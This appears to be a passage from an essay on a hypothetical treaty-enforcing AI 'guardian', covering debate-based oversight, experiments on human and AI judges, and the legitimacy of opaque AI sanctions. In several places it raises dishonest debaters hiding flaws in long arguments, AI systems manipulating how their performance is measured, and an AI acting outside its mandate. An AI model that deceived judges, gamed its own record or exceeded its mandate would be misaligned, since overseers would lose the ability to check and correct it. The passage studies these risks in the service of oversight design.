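A debater in this scheme can agree with its opponent, whereas a lawyer has to argue for the client. If the treaty required an AI advocate to contest every halt, the AI would sometimes have to defend a lie, but if it could concede in front of the panel, the university might reasonably doubt its loyalty. One compromise would be for the AI to tell the university privately that the halt looked justified, and leave the university's human lawyers to make whatever case remained.

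### Arguments too long to search

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested the idea with people debating physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither could find it.

They illustrate this with a huge number that is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors without finding any. The dishonest debater replies that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of those statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors that nobody can work out.

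The guardian's forecast could present the same difficulty. Suppose it rests on 10,000 steps, three of which contain fatal errors. A panel that checked 100 steps at random would miss all three about 97% of the time. The panel also couldn't just distrust long arguments, because a correct forecast might need 10,000 steps too, and the university's AI could always insist that there was an error somewhere.

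*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the prover, here the guardian, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, here the university's AI, says how probable each one is. The guardian must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the guardian cannot find a bad estimate, the university's AI wins. The university's AI therefore no longer has to locate the mistake among the 10,000 steps. It can give low probabilities to steps that look doubtful, and the guardian has to show that the doubt is unreasonable.

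Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using not much more computing power than the prover. However, some correct arguments lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which undermined the main theorem, and three of its authors found and fixed the error.

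Suppose the forecast holds only if 20 independent steps are all true. If each has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 67%. At 95% each, it is 36%. Hardly anyone can reliably tell 95% from 98%, so the guardian would probably lose the debate even if its forecast was right. The halt could rest on a sturdier argument, with three independent pieces of evidence, any one of which would prove that the job was training. If each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.9%. At 85% each, it is still 99.7%.

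### People judging AI debates

The theory does not establish how well real people judge debates. Early experiments were not very encouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate was not significantly better than asking a weak AI judge directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report better results for people. They analysed judgments from 507 people about 10 scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, one true and one false. For example, one choice was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. The person chose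 again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

| What people did | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Questioned a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
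| Read a debate, then voted in threes | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then voted in threes, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% after the debate, 62.2% after the discussion | No |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% after the debate, 57.1% after the discussion | No |

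The size of the main gain depends on who took part. Carro and colleagues wanted about half the participants to start with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. When one group was too large, they removed some of its members at random. Of the 92 people in the main experiment, 47 started with the right belief and 45 with the wrong one.

This balanced the general beliefs but not the answers to the specific questions. The researchers had written each false statement to fit the false belief, so people who held that belief initially answered only 20.0% of the specific questions correctly, much worse than guessing. Debate raised their score to 44.4% and the others' score from 61.7% to 70.2%. The overall gain of 16.3 points therefore came mostly from people who had started below chance, and the final overall score was only 7.6 points above chance.

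The overall gain depended on how many participants started with the right general belief. If 80% had, and each group had still improved by as much as it did, the gain would have been about 12 points. If only 20% had, the gain would have been about 21 points, but the final score would have been just under 50%. Reviewers who already trust a guardian that is usually right would be more like the first case, so a debate would have less to correct.

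The single adviser's result should also be read with care, because Carro and colleagues had it argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Anyone who always believed it would have been right only about half the time, and a guardian should do far better. Chance could also explain the difference between the final scores of the debate group (57.6%) and the adviser group (48.8%). More worryingly, the adviser raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

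### Panels of people and panels of AIs

Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might be less prone than a single judge to believe what they already wanted to believe. The voting results support this, although no panel ever met. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards. Many of the answers they used came from the main experiment, so the votes don't independently confirm its results.

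When confident votes counted for more, the accuracy of groups that started out mostly wrong rose from 19.4% to 44.4%, so most of them still reached the wrong answer. When people actually talked to one another, the discussion added almost nothing to what they had learned from the debate. An appeals panel could reasonably have each reviewer record a vote and a level of confidence before the panel discusses the case.

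Results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these judges probably already had most of the facts, so the debates gave them little new information.

The researchers also assigned general beliefs to AI judges and had them discuss the debates in panels. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels drawn from five different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. Those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a treaty authority that replaced its reviewers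 with many copies of one AI would be taking a risk.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a clearer pattern in programming and logic problems. One AI proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic was assigned a side to defend, and the judge could see the whole problem. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

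The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges checked much less once a critic appeared, and treated its objections as testimony to summarise. Where debate worked, the judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers, without rejecting many more right ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a treaty authority could test both conditions.

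### An AI advocate for the university

The university's AI would probably be weaker than the guardian. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies its opponent cannot refute, and the guarantee from Brown-Cohen and colleagues also requires an estimator that can roughly match the prover's computing effort. Elasky and colleagues' results don't show how much a weaker advocate could help, because the same model played proposer and critic in each of their pairings.

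An AI weaker than the guardian could still help reviewers assess the halt. If it noticed that the 41 files held ocean temperatures, the panel's engineers could open the files and check, however well the guardian argued otherwise. The forecast would be harder to challenge, because the university's AI would have to recognise a bad argument about research that it might not understand.

Irving and colleagues would use the same AI for both sides to make them equal. They also suggest letting each side see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not always easy to prove to the judge. A copy of the guardian with that access might notice that the researchers' nationalities had affected the decision. But it would also share the guardian's honest mistakes. If the guardian mistook the cloud network for a language model, its copy probably would too, and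 would advise the university to give up.

An AI from another developer would be less likely to make the same mistake, but it still might if it had learned from much of the same material. The treaty authority could give the university both the copy and the other developer's AI. The copy would look for anything the guardian had left out of its statement, and the other AI would examine the evidence from scratch.

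Both Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues could score their judges because they knew the right answers. The treaty authority could do the same with planted errors and old halts that inspectors have since checked. It could give these cases to some panels with an advocate and to others without one, then count the mistakes each group caught. It should also record whether the reviewers checked the advocate's objections or merely repeated them. AI systems trained to win arguments may learn to exploit judges' errors, so the authority would have to repeat these tests as the systems changed.

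There may never be a right answer against which to check the extra six months of the bar. The university's AI could still expose an assumption that the panel can assess, such as that the three new researchers will stay for the whole year when one has already resigned. The prover-estimator rule suggests that if the guardian cannot defend its forecast against reasonable doubts, the university should win that part of the appeal and the bar should fall to the six-month minimum.

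## May a decision stand if nobody can follow the reasons for it?

The university could win the second half of its appeal even though the guardian's forecast was right. It would get its clusters back six months early, and its researchers might then build the prohibited model. Upholding the full year would prevent this, but the panel would be punishing the university for reasons no person could state or test. Philosophers discuss this as a problem of legitimacy, which is an institution's right to make people obey it. An institution can lack that right even when its decisions are excellent.

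### The case for reasons that people can follow

The political philosopher John Rawls held that governments exercise power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He also held that governments must justify their use of power by public reason, giving reasons that citizens can assess. Rost argues that a superintelligence whose reasoning exceeded human understanding would fail this test, because people could not tell whether its justifications were acceptable.

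A supporter of the guardian could reply that Rawls's test applies to the constitution. People can understand the treaty that created the guardian without understanding every ruling made under it, and they can endorse the treaty because they fear that somebody will build a dangerous system in secret. This reply works for a power that people can describe in advance, such as halting undeclared training runs above a limit. It works less well for a power to impose whatever ban the guardian chooses based on its forecasts, because people who endorsed that would hardly know what they had agreed to.

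Another American philosopher, David Estlund, examined the idea that whoever knows best should decide. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument that Estlund opposed:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and people should judge the legitimacy of a procedure by its outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know more than others about which outcomes are better.
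3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Decision-making is therefore more likely to be legitimate if a knowledgeable elite controls it.

Estlund can accept that some people know better than others while denying that this gives them authority. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian, for example, may know exactly what a neighbour ought to eat without having any right to control the neighbour's diet. Estlund also requires that people be able to understand the justification for a procedure that governs them.

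The guardian has a better claim than the dietitian, because states gave it authority by treaty. But if the university asks at the appeal why it must stay off large clusters for a year, Estlund's point rules out the answer that the guardian knows better. Somebody has to show that the states gave the guardian the power to make this kind of judgement.

Danaher applies Estlund's worry to "algocracy", his word for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people participate and understand, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is space, so the staff cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. They know that the system exists to save space, but Danaher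 thinks knowing a system's purpose is not enough when a public authority uses force. If a tax agency relied on an algorithm to pick out likely evaders, people would need to be able to examine the factors it used, though not in fine detail.

He thinks legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedures, so he does not conclude that governments should give up such systems. They have to weigh the loss of understanding against gains such as collecting more of the tax people owe. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) questions an earlier step in the argument. It holds that opaque government is illegitimate only because it leads rulers to violate duties they owe the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have those duties in the relevant sense. Even if that is right, the states that appointed the guardian have such duties, and they should not be able to escape them by appointing something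 that has none.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this right on people's need for informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to them and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh's example of someone who lacks it is Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without ever telling him the charge. He cannot contest the charge, and he could not have avoided it by obeying the rules, because he does not know them. People have a strong claim to informed self-advocacy in hierarchical institutions that they cannot opt out of, and a guardian enforcing a worldwide treaty would be such an institution.

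Her right to an explanation requires decision-makers to give people a general description of the relevant rule and the main reasons for it or for applying it, along with free expert help in using this information. It usually doesn't require them to reveal what actually led them to a particular decision. One of her examples is an Australian algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments. It treated everyone's yearly income as if it had been earned evenly across the year, so it sent false debt notices to seasonal workers. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could show that their notices were wrong without knowing anything else about how the system had handled their case.

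The guardian could easily meet this standard for the halt by citing the limit on training runs and the saved models. It could not do so for the extra six months, because a university that cannot follow the forecast cannot learn what to do differently. Vredenburgh holds that when a high-stakes decision imposes harm, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to comply.

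Other philosophers doubt that any such general right exists. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Cordasco et al. argue that requiring explanations that outsiders can verify makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. A forecast of what a laboratory will build is probably a decision of this kind. But Cordasco et al. accept that legality, fairness or trust can still require a full explanation, and a sanction raises questions of legality and fairness more directly than a rejected job application does.

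In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), Sarid and Ben-Zvi base the duty to give reasons on respect for people as rational agents. They imagine an official who refuses an applicant a benefit. When the applicant asks why, the official explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and what she does to avoid bias. All of this may be true and reassuring, but it doesn't tell the applicant why she refused this claim. A guardian that answered the university by describing its own design and error rate would treat the university the same way.

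Sarid and Ben-Zvi regard this as a drawback that greater accuracy can outweigh. They also exempt systems whose results people can verify, such as facial recognition, where anyone can compare the two faces. That exemption would also cover the guardian's finding that the university was training a language model, since engineers can open the files. They worry more that unexplained decisions will accumulate. The sociologist Max Weber thought modern people believed they could find out how the world worked if they wanted to, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear that this belief could disappear from public life. A guardian that dealt only with large computing clusters would add little to that danger by itself.

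### The case for trusting a system that works

According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", as Rost summarises it, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. The university already has reason not to help create a dangerous AI system. If it would avoid that better by obeying the guardian than by trusting its own judgement, the guardian has authority over it in that matter, whether or not the university understands how the guardian decides.

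On Raz's view, the guardian has authority only where it improves on people's own judgement, and people must be able to assess how well it performs. A good record of identifying training runs would therefore not show that the guardian was also good at deciding how much research to give up for a safer world.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people can trust a system they do not understand as long as it is reliable and justifiable. Their example is paracetamol. Scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the agencies that regulate medicines. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee trust in it. If a simple formula for allocating donated organs gave a lower chance to patients who drove red sports cars, people would trust it less because they could understand it.

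Babic and colleagues call a system justifiable if there are acceptable ethical reasons for the way it distributes benefits and harms, even if those reasons did not produce its decisions. They compare this to an appeal court, which asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate the judge's actual motives. They allow exceptions in extreme cases, such as when there is evidence of a bribe. The census case, in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason, suggests that courts need a somewhat larger exception.

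Babic and colleagues also think that people should do the justifying, because facts alone cannot settle which values should come first. So their argument supports upholding a bar only if a person can defend it, though that person need not understand how the guardian works. An official might tell the university, as a reason, that 30% of laboratories with similar forecasts had gone on to break the treaty, and that the states thought preventing this justified six more months of the bar. People could check the figure. The university could reply that the other 70% had done nothing further wrong, and that the official's reason did not distinguish it from them.

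This view is appealing largely because people so often rely on experts. But a patient offered paracetamol can refuse it, or take it and see whether the headache goes away, and can ask another doctor. Researchers can compare patients who took the drug with patients who took a dummy pill. The university cannot refuse the bar or get a second opinion from a human expert, because no human can follow the forecast.

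Central banks, which Rost discusses, are a closer comparison because people cannot refuse their decisions. A borrower has to live with the interest rate and may not understand why the bank set it. But legislators and their economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors, and replace them through the appointments process. The borrower can reasonably rely on the bank partly because somebody outside it can judge its decisions. There may be nobody outside the guardian who can judge its forecast. A central bank also sets one policy for the whole economy rather than singling out a household for what it expects that household to do next year.

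### Can people judge the guardian by its record?

Rost thinks that a radical difference in ability undermines both routes to legitimacy. People cannot assess the guardian's reasons, as Rawls requires. They also cannot assess its record, as Raz requires, because that takes a measure of success that does not depend on the guardian. Rost gives three grounds for doubting that people would have one:

- The system's actions change what happens, so people can't easily tell how things would have gone without it.
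- The system can predict how people will measure its performance and influence those measurements.
- The system may be the only one able to tell whether the measurements capture what people care about. People would then need abilities like the system's own in order to evaluate it independently.

These problems are serious for a superintelligence that manages an economy, but much less so for one that halts computing jobs. A halt leaves the evidence on the disks, so people can check whether the guardian was right without having to imagine a world in which it didn't exist.

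Even an honest guardian could have a misleading record. If it halted only the 100 most obvious training runs and let 50 hidden ones continue, every halt would be correct. Random checks on the jobs it allowed would expose the hidden runs, provided inspectors chose the sample and collected the evidence without the guardian's help.

Rost's third ground applies even to a narrow mandate. The treaty sets its limit in computing operations because its drafters expected dangerous models to need enormous amounts of computing. If researchers found a method that needed far less, the guardian could enforce the limit perfectly while the danger grew, and it might be the only one to notice. But human inspectors enforcing the same limit would have the same problem. To review a halt, a panel needs to know whether the guardian applied the treaty correctly, and the record can show that. The states would have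 to keep reviewing separately whether the treaty makes people safer.

One-year bars are closer to the cases that worry Rost. Even sealed forecasts about other laboratories would only partly test the guardian's predictions, and they would hardly test its predictions of rare disasters. Rost's argument seems too strong for halts, partly right for ordinary bars, and right for bars that depend on a tiny chance of catastrophe. Rost comes close to this view by suggesting that such a system should work only where people can assess the outcomes.

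A narrow mandate might not stay narrow. Rost points out that legislatures may keep giving new tasks to a system that has done well, and that in an emergency the system may act outside its mandate and win approval afterwards. Each extension could look reasonable on its own. But a good record on computing jobs would not show how well the guardian would handle, for example, biology laboratories, so the states should require a separate record in each new area before extending its power there.

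### Four rules for the guardian

The strictest rule would let the guardian act only on reasons that people can check. It would protect appellants from mistakes that nobody could find and keep the right of appeal worth having. Suppose that in one year the guardian wants to bar 100 laboratories but can give checkable reasons for only 80, and that 18 of the other 20 would go on to build a prohibited model. The rule would protect two harmless laboratories but leave 18 dangerous projects running. The guardian could stop some of those projects by using forecasts that nobody can follow to decide where to send inspectors. A forecast could then lead to an inspection, but the guardian would bar a laboratory only if the inspectors found something.

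The states could instead let the guardian find the facts while people write the rules. The guardian would report what a laboratory had done, and a schedule in the treaty would fix the penalty. This would keep decisions about values with people. It would also partly meet the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's requirement, as Rost explains it, that legitimate law come from discussion among free and equal citizens. However, people cannot write rules for dangers they have not foreseen. If somebody discovered how to train a dangerous model with 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a tenth of the amount that requires approval, the guardian could not act until the states amended the treaty.

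This arrangement would also need a firm definition of a fact, one that limits the guardian's findings to what has already happened. If the laboratory had wiped its disks, the panel might have to take the guardian's word for what had been on them. But a forecast such as "this laboratory has a 30% chance of breaking the treaty" also sounds like a finding of fact. If the states wrote a schedule that added six months for any forecast above 25%, people would have written the rule, but the university would still be kept off its clusters because of a number it could not examine.

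A third possibility is to require fuller reasons for heavier sanctions, much as Canadian courts do with officials and as Vredenburgh's attention to the stakes suggests. The guardian could pause a job for a few hours with a one-line explanation, but it would need specific evidence for a six-month bar and a complete, checkable case for a year. This would protect the people with the most to lose without preventing a quick response. But the most dangerous project may also be the hardest to explain, in which case the guardian could stop it only briefly before the laboratory was free to resume. The treaty would also have to treat repeated pauses as one longer sanction, since 365 one-day pauses would have the same effect as a one-year bar.

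The most permissive rule would accept unexplained decisions if the guardian had a good enough measured record. This rule would best protect the possible victims of a dangerous system, who are not represented at the appeal. In the example of the 20 unexplained bars, it would stop all 18 dangerous projects. But the two harmless laboratories would lose a year without learning what the guardian had got wrong, so they could not correct the error. Tshilidzi Marwala's *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) argues that even a statistically optimal decision can be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

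The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, as Rost describes it, supports the same complaint. It holds that people are unfree if somebody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is always used kindly. A panel that had to uphold whatever it couldn't follow would not control the guardian. Harms could go unprevented under this rule too. If the guardian had a blind spot that its record did not cover, reviewers who had learned to rely on the record might stop looking for blind spots.

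Adding a human official to approve each decision would not necessarily help. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that an accurate system can still lead to poor results when people use it. He describes an experiment in which participants identified deceptive hotel reviews correctly 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an assistant that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, and they put in less effort with the better one. If officials had to approve the guardian's bars, the relevant track record would be that of the officials and the guardian together.

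The table shows how each rule applies to the university, assuming that the panel's engineers have confirmed the saved models and that the treaty sets a bar of at least six months for an undeclared run.

| Rule | The halt | First six months of the bar | Second six months of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on reasons people can check | Stands, because of the saved models | Stands, because the run was undeclared | Falls, because nobody can check the forecast |
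| The guardian finds facts and people write the rules | Stands | Stands | Falls, unless the treaty sets a longer bar for concealment |
| Fuller reasons for heavier sanctions | Stands, and a pause of a few hours could have stood on the power trace alone | Stands | Falls, though the panel could order regular inspections instead |
| Accept unexplained decisions on a measured record | Stands, if the guardian's past halts were nearly always right | Stands, on the same record | Stands only if sealed forecasts about similar laboratories proved accurate |

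The choice between the rules therefore matters only for the second six months. For that period, requiring fuller reasons seems the best starting point, because inspections would prevent much of the harm that a bar would, while letting the university continue its climate research. A good forecasting record could justify the inspections, which do far less damage than a bar if the guardian is wrong.

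Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest case for every rule. Suppose the guardian says a laboratory's next experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of killing millions of people, and nobody can follow its reasons. The guardian's record could not confirm the figure, and the experiment might be entirely lawful. But the expected loss is 100 lives for every million people who could die, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a clear explanation. The states could let the guardian impose a short pause, require a vote by human representatives to extend it, and pay the laboratory for the lost time. The laboratory would still not know why it had to stop, but it would not bear the whole cost of protecting everyone else.
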